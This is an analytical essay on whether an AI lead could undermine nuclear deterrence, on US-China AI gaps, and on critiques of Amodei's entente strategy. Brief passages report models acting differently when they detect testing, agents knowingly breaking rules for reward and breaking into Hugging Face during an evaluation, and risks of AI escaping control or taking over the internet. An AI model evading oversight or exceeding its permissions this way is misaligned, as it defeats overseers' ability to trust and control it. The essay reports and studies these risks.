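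Countries have seized territory from nuclear powers and held it for a time without provoking a nuclear strike. Argentina invaded Britain's Falkland Islands in 1982, and Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. But both territories were small, and a nuclear threat is most believable when a country is about to lose everything, so a careful attacker would take a little at a time. This approach is more plausible than the three methods in the main text because it requires no breakthrough in finding submarines. It is not a disarming strike, though, because the defender keeps all its nuclear weapons.

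### Who is the attacker?

Amodei doesn't name the attacker in the paragraph, but the rest of the essay makes it fairly clear. In the footnote, the attacker calls "our" bluff and conquers "us". Soon afterwards, he argues that an authoritarian country must not be the first to have AI that builds better AI, and that it makes no sense to sell the Chinese Communist Party tools with which to "possibly conquer us militarily".

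The methods he chose would also suit an attack on democracies. Britain's deterrent consists entirely of submarines and France's of submarines and aircraft, while all of America's land-based missiles are in fixed silos. An American attack on China would have to find missile launchers that move by road, and Amodei does not mention those launchers.

But an AI that could do these things for China, such as finding American submarines, could presumably do them for the United States too. The essay does not discuss that possibility, although it recommends that democracies "match and outclass" autocracies militarily and gain predominance in powerful AI.

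The United States might be better placed than China to use such an AI. China has somewhat more than 600 nuclear warheads. Aiming two at each of America's 400 silo missiles, in case one failed, would take 800, before counting any for submarine bases, airfields or a second attack. The United States has about 1,700 deployed warheads, more than enough to aim two at each of China's roughly 350 silos. Even if AI located every American weapon, China would have to build more weapons before it could attack them all.

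A Chinese official could easily apply the essay's argument to China's own position. If Amodei is right that the stakes are too high to trust a deterrent against a rival's country of geniuses, China cannot trust its own deterrent against an American one. His reassurance about who would attack whom depends on democracies having good intentions, and China has no reason to rely on that.

In footnote 33, Amodei advises only democracies to protect their deterrents. If the aim is to keep the peace, it would be safer for China's deterrent to survive too, because a government that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to use them early. He partly recognises this danger in footnote 34, where he writes that it could be destabilising if countries disagree about how effective the deterrent is.

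Rivals would probably judge the same lead differently, because AI is hard to observe from outside. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says this limits the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, since a rival may not know when the other side has crossed an important threshold. Even visible actions are easy to misread. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) described a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

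### Do the three methods work?

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to defeat its ability to retaliate, called its second-strike capability. Luisa Rodriguez discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast with two researchers, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani. Lalwani explained that a "splendid first strike", which destroys an entire arsenal at once, would require the attacker to pinpoint every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

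**Submarines.** AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from huge numbers of sensors. But the sensors still have to pick up a signal, and light and radio waves do not travel far in seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines in a large and noisy ocean. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the podcast, an attacker would have to find every submarine at once, with no margin for error.

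Sinking every submarine is much harder than sinking any one of them. Suppose ten are at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 35% chance of sinking all ten. Even with a 99% chance for each, it has about a 10% chance of missing at least one, and a single American submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

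The chances may not be independent, however. A new kind of sensor that revealed one submarine would probably reveal most of the others, so a country's whole fleet could become vulnerable within a few years. Small fleets are also much easier targets. Britain normally has only one armed nuclear submarine on patrol, with the others in port or in training, so Amodei's fear is more plausible for Britain than for the United States.

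An attacker that finds a rival's submarines must also sink them. It needs a weapon close enough to hit each submarine before it moves away, and it has to hit all of them at nearly the same time, because the loss of one could lead the rival government to order the others to fire. AI cannot do this without ships, aircraft, torpedoes or missiles in the right places.

An influence operation could try to persuade a leader not to order retaliation, or persuade officers to disobey the order. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could "essentially" brainwash many people if it was part of their daily lives and could influence them over months or years. A submarine crew on patrol has no ordinary internet access, but its members could have talked to an AI every day before they left.

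Still, the attacker would need to win over many people without anyone reporting it. Several underground crews can send the launch order to the same American silo missiles, so winning over one crew would not be enough. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An attacker could find out whether each captain would obey it only by attacking. Influence could help a disarming strike a little, but relying on it would be reckless.

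**Launch-detection satellites** detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, so an early warning gives the president a few minutes to fire America's silo missiles before they are destroyed. A successful cyberattack could take away much of that time.

But disabling the satellites would not destroy any warheads. The attacker would still have to hit every silo, ground radars might still detect the incoming warheads, and submarines at sea can retaliate even without early warning. A sudden satellite failure might also alert the defender, which could look for other signs of an attack and raise its forces' readiness. Making the satellites keep reporting that nothing was happening would be much more useful, but the attacker would have to deceive the analysts as well as break into the system.

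The three methods would work better together than separately. If the attacker blinded the satellites and destroyed the silos, the defender would have only its bombers and submarines left, and the attacker could concentrate on those. The methods' weaknesses mean that Amodei's passage falls far short of describing a disarming strike. But he offered the methods as examples of what AI might invent, so those weaknesses do not prove that the deterrent is safe.

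### What more would a disarming strike need?

Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker would have to destroy almost all of a rival's silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. The exact share depends on how much damage the attacker would accept in return. A leader prepared to lose two cities could attempt a strike that a more cautious leader would not.

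Most of the work would be physical:

| Task | Cyber or physical? | What AI could add | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the silos | Physical, and mostly done already | Little | Telling which silos hold missiles |
| Track mobile launchers | Physical sensors, with software to read the images | Recognising launchers and their movements | Decoys, tunnels and attacks on the satellites |
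| Find submarines | Physical sensors, with software to combine the signals | Picking out faint sounds | Finding every submarine at the same time |
| Destroy everything together | Physical | Better guidance and cheaper weapons | Building and positioning enough weapons in secret |
| Blind the warning system | Mostly cyber | Finding and using software flaws | Deceiving ground radars and analysts too |
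| Stop the order to retaliate | Cyber and human | Breaking into communications, influencing officers | Backup channels and standing orders |
| Shoot down surviving missiles | Physical | Better tracking and cheaper interceptors | Stopping nearly all of them |

Radar satellites show how AI could change one of these tasks. They can see through clouds and in the dark, and *AI and ISR* reports that a moderately sized constellation could plausibly watch most likely deployment areas for mobile missiles nearly continuously. A launcher could no longer hide by moving at night, one of the countermeasures Winter-Levy and Lalwani list. It could still hide in a tunnel or among decoys, and its owner could attack the satellites.

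Even with missile defence, an attacker would need a nearly perfect first strike. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and the attacker destroys 95% of them. If the country fires the remaining 30 and the attacker's defences stop 80%, six get through.

Reaching strength 3 on the scale would not be enough to get a country to strength 4, because so much of the work is physical. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so it would have to trust its AI's estimate of success on the first attempt, with its own cities at stake.

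The best argument that an AI lead could still let a country disarm a rival is that AI could make weapons faster and cheaper to produce. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because attackers don't know where every target is and lack missiles that are accurate and fast enough. The version published by AI Frontiers argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. The leading country could then build the necessary sensors and weapons quickly and cheaply, while a country with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

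That would solve much of the physical problem, and it could happen before the mid-2030s if AI speeds up manufacturing sooner than expected. But the defender does not have to match everything the attacker builds. A decoy or a tunnel may cost much less than the sensors needed to spot it, and the defender's own AI will make decoys and tunnels cheaper too.

The attacker would also have to stay ahead long enough to build everything it needed. Even the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for could end well before a new network of ocean sensors was complete, unless AI research kept widening that lead.

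### Does the strategy need a weaker deterrent?

Deterring a rival from, say, invading Taiwan is different from coercing it, which here means using a threat to make it change what it is already doing. Amodei and Anthropic have written about both.

The entente plan is partly coercive, because Amodei meant its "stick" to make adversaries give up competing with democracies rather than face "a superior foe". His January 2026 proposals are also partly coercive, since they would "contain" autocracies, weaken them from the inside and limit their use of AI for repression. Limiting what a government does to its own citizens goes well beyond deterring an invasion.

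Other passages are about defence. In the entente plan, Amodei wanted democracies to be strong enough not to be "undermined, conquered, or sabotaged". He listed "mutual defense" among the coalition's aims in June 2026. In a CBS News interview reported by Ma, he spoke of having to "defend our country from autocratic adversaries". On ChinaTalk he said it was important to achieve "a balance of power" in the next few years, although in the same conversation he wanted the United States to be ahead.

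In its *2028* paper, Anthropic wants a lead to deter aggression, get democracies "favorable terms" with authoritarian states, and give Washington leverage over Beijing. That leverage is milder than the entente's stick because a government can use it over trade without threatening war. The paper does not discuss whether AI could undo China's nuclear deterrent.

Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* describes the entente plan as a proposal for democracies to use superior weapons technology to "dominate" autocracies, though it accepts that Amodei's concern about authoritarianism is sincere. "Dominate" is a fair word for keeping a permanent advantage and using it to set terms. It would mislead readers who took it to mean conquest or a first strike, since the plan includes neither and offers adversaries a bargain.

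Containing a rival does not require disarming it either. The United States contained the Soviet Union for about four decades without disarming it, and during roughly the last two decades, thousands of Soviet warheads could reach American cities.

Coercion is harder to separate from the nuclear question. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia but cannot get whatever it wants, because Russia can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. China's leaders might make concessions on trade under pressure. But if they can still destroy American cities, they are much less likely to accept democratic AI services that help their citizens remove them from power, however good the coalition's drones are.

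Amodei has not addressed a limit on the entente's military stick. If China's deterrent holds, superior AI could protect Taiwan and give the coalition more leverage on smaller matters, but it probably could not force the Communist Party to put its own rule at risk. That would require the deterrent to fail. As Winter-Levy and Lalwani told Rodriguez, a state whose AI undermined nuclear deterrence could be unrivalled in its ability to threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries. Amodei hasn't argued that the strategy depends on undermining deterrence, and shared benefits might persuade some governments without any threat. But the more supporters expect the stick to achieve against China, the more their case depends on strength 4 being true.

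### What Amodei has said in interviews

Amodei was somewhat plainer in his February 2026 interview with Patel. He said there would be "distinguished points" in AI's progress, which different countries would reach at different times. His first example was nuclear deterrence, and he said he didn't know whether it would remain stable. His other example was a point after which one side might have "offensive cyber dominance".

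He expected the side that reached such a point first to have the stronger position in negotiations over the world order, and he wanted democracies to get there first. This is the closest he has come to suggesting that a weakened deterrent might help democracies. He did not say that they should weaken China's. But in his account, the same thresholds that would be dangerous if an autocracy crossed them first could also give democracies leverage.

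Amodei immediately put limits on how democracies should use such an advantage. He said there are "extreme actions you're not willing to take", and that taking complete control would not be right anyway. He did not list them, but they presumably include a nuclear first strike, which could kill millions of people even if it worked perfectly.

Patel also challenged Amodei on his remark that autocracy might become unacceptable once powerful AI exists. He replied that he had been exploring that view, not necessarily endorsing it. He described a more interventionist position, that authoritarian countries with AI would be so hard to displace that "you just need to get rid of them from the beginning". He objected that if democracies committed to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would act now in ways that could cause instability, and that overthrowing them all might not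 be possible.

These objections are practical, and Amodei did not reject the position on principle. He said it might turn out to be right or too extreme. Critics can reasonably find that alarming, but it is not a proposal to disarm anyone, because the position is about who governs a country and Amodei declined to commit to it.

He has also warned that war could become more likely if both sides had powerful AI and were unsure whose would win. Each might put its own chance of victory at 90%, though they could not both be right. He meant this as an argument against letting China have equally good AI. The warning applies just as well to a country that is ahead and believes its AI has found all the enemy's submarines.

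By September 2026 he was publicly emphasizing talks. Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reported that he compared the AI race to Cold War nuclear tensions and called for talks like those on arms control. The headline described him as seeking "disarmament negotiations", which would require both sides to agree to restraint rather than one side disarming the other by force. The last of his three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

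### Where each text falls on the scale

Each rating in the table is based on the text's strongest claim about what a lead could do, even if that claim is hedged or about a rival's lead. A text would need to recommend disarming a rival to get a 5.

| Text | Words or claim that justify the rating | Whose advantage? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | "use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)" | Democracies' | 2 |
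| Amodei and Pottinger, op-ed, January 2025 | "a historic advantage" | Democracies' | 1 |
| Amodei, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | China could turn equally good AI into military dominance | China's | 2 |
| Amodei on ChinaTalk, February 2025 | "we have to worry about them dominating us with the technology" | China's | 2 |
| Anthropic's filing, March 2025 | "strategic advantages when properly leveraged" | America's | 1 |
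| OpenAI's filing, March 2025 | America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing" | America's | 1 |
| Google's filing, March 2025 | America's lead is "not assured" | America's | 1 |
| OpenAI's letter to the White House, October 2025 | "the next generation of defense and intelligence capabilities" | America's | 1 |
| Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | AI "could devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines" | An autocracy's | 4, hedged |
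| Amodei to Patel, February 2026 | "Is a nuclear deterrent still stable in the world of AI? I don't know" | Either side's | 4, hedged |
| Anthropic, *2028*, May 2026 | "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression" | America's | 2 |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | "World War II Marines facing an army of medieval swordsmen" | Either side's | 2 |
| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Slower progress "without sacrificing" America's lead | America's | 1, possibly 2 |

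The other company leaders' best-known statements, including Altman's 2024 op-ed, are at strength 1. *The Adolescence of Technology* also makes a claim at strength 3, that sufficiently powerful AI could "likely" compromise any computer system in the world. Amodei was more confident about this claim than about nuclear weapons.

Two of the ratings are debatable. Anthropic's *2028* paper could be a 1, since it never says outright that America would win a war. The September essay could be a 2 because of the phrase "militarily existential", which The Straits Times letter quotes. Amodei also worried in the September essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He was describing AI that nobody controls, so this is weak evidence of what a country could do with a lead, even though it sounds like strength 3.

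None of the texts reaches 5. Amodei's phrase "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" comes closest in tone, and a government could use it to justify sabotaging nuclear forces. But he was writing about intelligence services and did not mention nuclear weapons there. When he did write about attacks on a nuclear deterrent, he advised democracies to protect their own.

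## How large is the lead, and what has it bought so far?

In 2026, most estimates put the best American models roughly four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The American lead in chips is much larger. The clearest benefit so far has been defensive. In April, selected organisations got early access to an American model that was unusually good at hacking, and used it to fix their software.

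### How many months?

The US government estimates the lead at eight months. CAISI, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine sets of problems in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the sets were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on the answers.

CAISI analysed the results much as examiners compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a score for ability and each problem a score for difficulty, and the difference between the two scores determines the chance that the model solves the problem. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

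On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so its odds were about 12 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The gap depended on the subject. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On hacking, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 scored about 32%, which CAISI estimated from part of the test. So the American lead was widest in one of the skills that matter most to the military argument.

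DeepSeek's own published results imply a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, while a company can choose which results to publish.

The research group Epoch AI reached a similar answer with an index that combines many tests into one score. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its figures run to December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and the best Chinese models about 145. Epoch AI calculated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the nine-point gap equals a little under eight months of progress.

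Anthropic's May 2026 estimate of "at least several months" is therefore fair. The China researcher Kyle Chan had similarly told a House committee in April that the lag was "several months or more".

Some later estimates of the lead are shorter. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate for Chinese models that anyone can download. Epoch AI also found a four-month gap in early 2026, but it compared downloadable models with closed ones, regardless of country. Neither figure covers the models that Chinese companies keep private, and Anthropic thinks these companies are increasingly keeping their best models private.

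Reports that the gap has almost vanished mostly use percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). The index used Arena scores (Fortune, 2026), which come from people who compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

An Arena score has no natural zero, so a percentage of it means very little. If the top score is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small difference, but Arena scores can miss larger ones, because someone asking for a recipe or a cover letter would not notice that one model is much better at breaking into computers.

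ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. Both suggest that Chinese models gained ground over the summer, but the same caution applies, because nobody can convert a percentage into months without knowing how fast the underlying score rises.

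CAISI's estimate also compares only publicly released models, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. With that model included, the American lead in April would probably have been longer, unless Chinese companies had an equally good unreleased model.

China's position also depends partly on smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate these gains from what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, data and staff, because they want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that mostly copies would slow down too, while one that relies on its own research would catch up.

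### Seven months, two years and three years

The argument for a decisive lead involves three very different numbers. The table converts each into points on Epoch AI's index, using the recent pace of 14 points a year, and shows two well-known models separated by about that many points.

| Lead | Where the number comes from | Index points | Similar gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Epoch AI's average since 2023 | 8 | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 |
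| 12 months | Low end of what Anthropic thinks the US could secure | 14 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 |
| 24 months | High end of the same range | 28 | GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| 36 months | Amodei's comparison of Marines with swordsmen | 42 | Half as large again as GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro |

Only the first number is a measurement. The 12 to 24 months depend on the US government doing what Anthropic asked for in the same paper, and the three years come from an illustration about powerful AI.

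None of this suggests that the United States has a decisive advantage today, and Amodei does not claim it does. If a country with an eight-month lead in AI needs 18 months to field a new weapon and its rival needs 12, the leader would have sole use of the weapon for only two months. Bauschard asked how "a marginal advantage on a frontier model" becomes military domination. The present lead is probably too small for that, except perhaps in hacking.

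Amodei could reply that each month of a lead will soon count for more, because AI progress has sped up since the summer. If models improved at three times their recent pace, a 12-month lead would be as large in ability as a three-year lead is now. But his comparison already assumes a great acceleration, with several centuries of progress in weapons happening in three years, so it can't also be evidence that one year would be enough.

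How soon the lead could grow depends on how much export controls slow China down. Suppose that it was eight months in May 2026 and that American progress stays steady. The lead would then reach each length on these dates:

| Chinese progress, compared with American | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters as fast | September 2027 | September 2031 | September 2035 |
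| Half as fast | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2031 |
| A quarter as fast | October 2026 | February 2028 | June 2029 |

A 12-month lead by 2028 would thus require only a moderate slowdown in Chinese progress. A 24-month lead by the end of 2028 would require Chinese progress to fall to about half the American rate. Even at that rate, a three-year lead would take until 2031. Amodei himself doubts that chip controls can give the United States more than a few years before China makes its own advanced chips.

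The lead is also short for its other purpose, giving American companies time to work on safety. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If American companies paused for a year while China kept going, they would lose a lead of several months and fall behind.

That may be why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed speed limits on AI research while still wanting to keep export controls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a safe slowdown would take many years. He considers the American lead "nowhere near that long", so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably need an agreement with China.

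### The lead in compute

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage lies in compute rather than in how many months ahead its research is. He puts the research lead at a few months and calls it "functionally illusory" if China can steal or distil the results. But he estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, which is much harder to copy.

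Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China. Parrack thinks that would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China fields. This would be a large advantage in numbers, whereas Amodei's Marines win because their weapons are better. It would also depend on the American government being able to direct chips that private companies own and mostly use to serve customers.

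In *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It expects this to reach 141,000 by early 2028, which would still be far short of the millions of chips that Amodei thought powerful AI would need.

A single site is weaker evidence than a national total, because Chinese companies can spread their work over many data centres or rent chips abroad. But the gap at that site fits what analysts expect of Chinese chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.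 If it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

American chip exports could shrink this gap much faster than Chinese chip production could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

The shortage appears to be starting to slow Chinese companies. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If releases came every 12 months and each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress half as fast, as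 in the middle row of the table of dates.

The slowdown would be milder if Moonshot used the extra time to make each model better. Suppose every new model is seven months behind the American frontier at release. The gap would grow to 13 months just before the next release if models came out every six months, and to 19 months if they came out every 12. Averaged over time, the gap would be only three months larger with the longer wait.

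Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has also delayed its flagship GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The article attributes the delay to the new American rule on overseas data centres and to stronger measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation. The rule had been in force for only a week by then, so earlier shortages and the measures against distillation probably explain more of the delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the same pressures. If these reports are right, the lead may grow in 2027, but as of early December no published test could yet have shown it.

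### Mythos Preview as a test

Claude Mythos Preview comes closest so far to testing what a lead in AI can do. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

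The best-documented result is from the web browser Firefox. Anthropic reported in May that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. Anthropic was describing its own product, and the count doesn't show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. Still, fixing that many is a real gain for everyone who uses the browser.

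It is less clear how much of the gain came from Mythos Preview being a better model. Firefox's developers also had a reason to make an unusual effort, and an older model might have found many of the same bugs with the same effort. A fair test would run both models on the same code with the same budget.

On 9 June, about two months after releasing Mythos Preview to a few partners, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The break-in shows that a second American company had AI capable of serious attacks about three months after Mythos Preview's restricted release, though it does not establish that OpenAI had matched that model.

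If the eight-month lag that CAISI measured holds, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. It could well take longer, because CAISI's estimate left out Mythos Preview and the American lead was wider in hacking than in other subjects. Successful distillation would bring the date forward, and anyone who stole the model itself would have its capabilities immediately.

Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. His claim is reasonable if it means governments have to care who gets such a model first. Anthropic pointed out that if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. One Chinese analyst wrote that the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun" while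 China was still sharpening swords.

The episode also supports the idea that a lead turns into cyber power quickly, since Firefox's developers needed no new factories and had results within weeks. It shows that whoever holds the lead can decide who benefits. In this case a company decided, and it led American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

It is much weaker evidence that a lead could defeat any cyber defence (strength 3). Firefox's developers wanted Mythos Preview to find their mistakes, and anyone can read the browser's code. A military opponent would hide its software, disconnect its most important machines and watch for intruders. Finding ten thousand flaws in ordinary programs does not show whether an attacker could get into a Chinese command network, stay there unnoticed and disable it at the right moment in a war.

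There is no public evidence that any state has used Mythos Preview, or the lead it represented, against a rival's forces. An intelligence agency that had done so would probably keep it secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the model would have failed.

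## Would seeking a decisive lead make democracies safer?

Critics of the entente strategy argue that nobody may be able to control the AI that wins the race, that rivals may attack before America outclasses them, that democracies may misuse a lead themselves, and that an agreement with China could be safer. The threat of attack comes closest to defeating the strategy, but only in its most ambitious form, in which a lead undoes China's nuclear deterrent. The risk of misuse means democracies would need new safeguards at home before they had the lead. The arguments about control and an agreement with China depend on unknowns such as how hard it is to control very capable AI and whether inspectors could catch a country that cheated.

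### Can the winner control what it builds?

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark called the entente strategy a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose as soon as either one reaches the finish line, because its AI escapes human control.

He argued that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He also thought that if the United States raced, China almost certainly would too, and that both would then cut corners on safety. If he is right about all of this, it doesn't matter which country wins, because neither would know how to control the AGI it built.

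The evidence that control is difficult has grown since he wrote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the best models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes then behave differently. It also cites AI systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. These cases show that today's training methods are unreliable, though better ones may be possible.

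It is less certain that China would race. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. They worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. Anthropic replies that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Both can be right, because a government can spend heavily on AI for factories and armies without aiming at superintelligence.

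Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI. He replies to critics like Tegmark that denying chips to autocracies gives democracies time to build carefully. Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate them.

Anthropic also thinks Chinese companies are less careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick to get around refusals, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That is a good reason to worry about criminals using Chinese models, but much weaker evidence about which country would better control a superintelligent system, since nobody has had to do that yet.

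The argument about time is sound but incomplete. If making a new system safe takes 18 months, a company with a 24-month lead over China can do the work and still be ahead, but an eight-month lead would be too short. However, a lead over China does not slow competition between American companies. If Anthropic paused for six months, it might still be ahead of DeepSeek but well behind OpenAI.

With several developers, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one company releases a dangerous system. Export controls cannot fix this problem, so Amodei's September 2026 call for companies to slow down is very important to his own argument.

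The coalition also can't use the same part of its lead for both safety and military superiority. If it spends 12 months of its lead on safety, its rival catches up by 12 months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead in this way. But a government that fears its rival may never think it is safe to do so.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI could give one country a decisive military advantage only if the technology improved extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would keep up. But very fast progress also gives researchers the least time to work out how to control each new system, so the conditions that would make a lead most powerful would also make the leading country most likely to lose control of its AI.

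How much risk is worth taking also depends on how bad the alternative is. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not.

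Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, there is a 2% chance that China loses control and an 18% chance that China dominates the world. A government that thought these outcomes equally bad would build, since the 10% risk from building is less than the combined 20% risk from holding back. But if it thought losing control was more than about twice as bad as Chinese domination, it would hold back. Someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction and Chinese domination to mean a harsh dictatorship should therefore want a much lower risk than 10% before going ahead.

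Tegmark proposes that countries instead develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Nobody could deploy AGI until its developer had shown quantitatively that it was safe. He gives the example of jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% per hour.

It is hard to decide where to draw the line. Companies already sell general-purpose agents that write software and do research autonomously for long periods, and nobody knows how to calculate the probability of losing control of one. But Tegmark's proposal doesn't require selling chips to China. His main objection is to "scaling quickly", the step of the entente strategy that Amodei abandoned in September. If a few extra years are enough to make powerful AI safe, the rest of the strategy withstands this objection;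 otherwise, it fails no matter how far ahead the coalition is.

### Would rivals wait to be outclassed?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that governments will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominating AI. It calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who is now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

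They reason that the country that is behind is in danger whether or not the leading country keeps control of its AI. Losing control could kill everyone, and keeping it could let the leading country do as it likes with its rivals. A government that expects either outcome has a strong reason to act first.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that new AI-designed weapons might give a country. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with much better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons, for example by using sensors that make the ocean "transparent", AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that nothing gets through.

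On the five-point scale, the first level is roughly strength 2 or 3 and the second is strength 4. The paper presents these weapons as possibilities, much as Amodei did when he doubted that nuclear deterrence would hold.

Sabotage could start with spies reading a company's internal messages and hackers then quietly corrupting a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. A government could escalate by openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply, or by firing missiles at the building. A company could put its data centre underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

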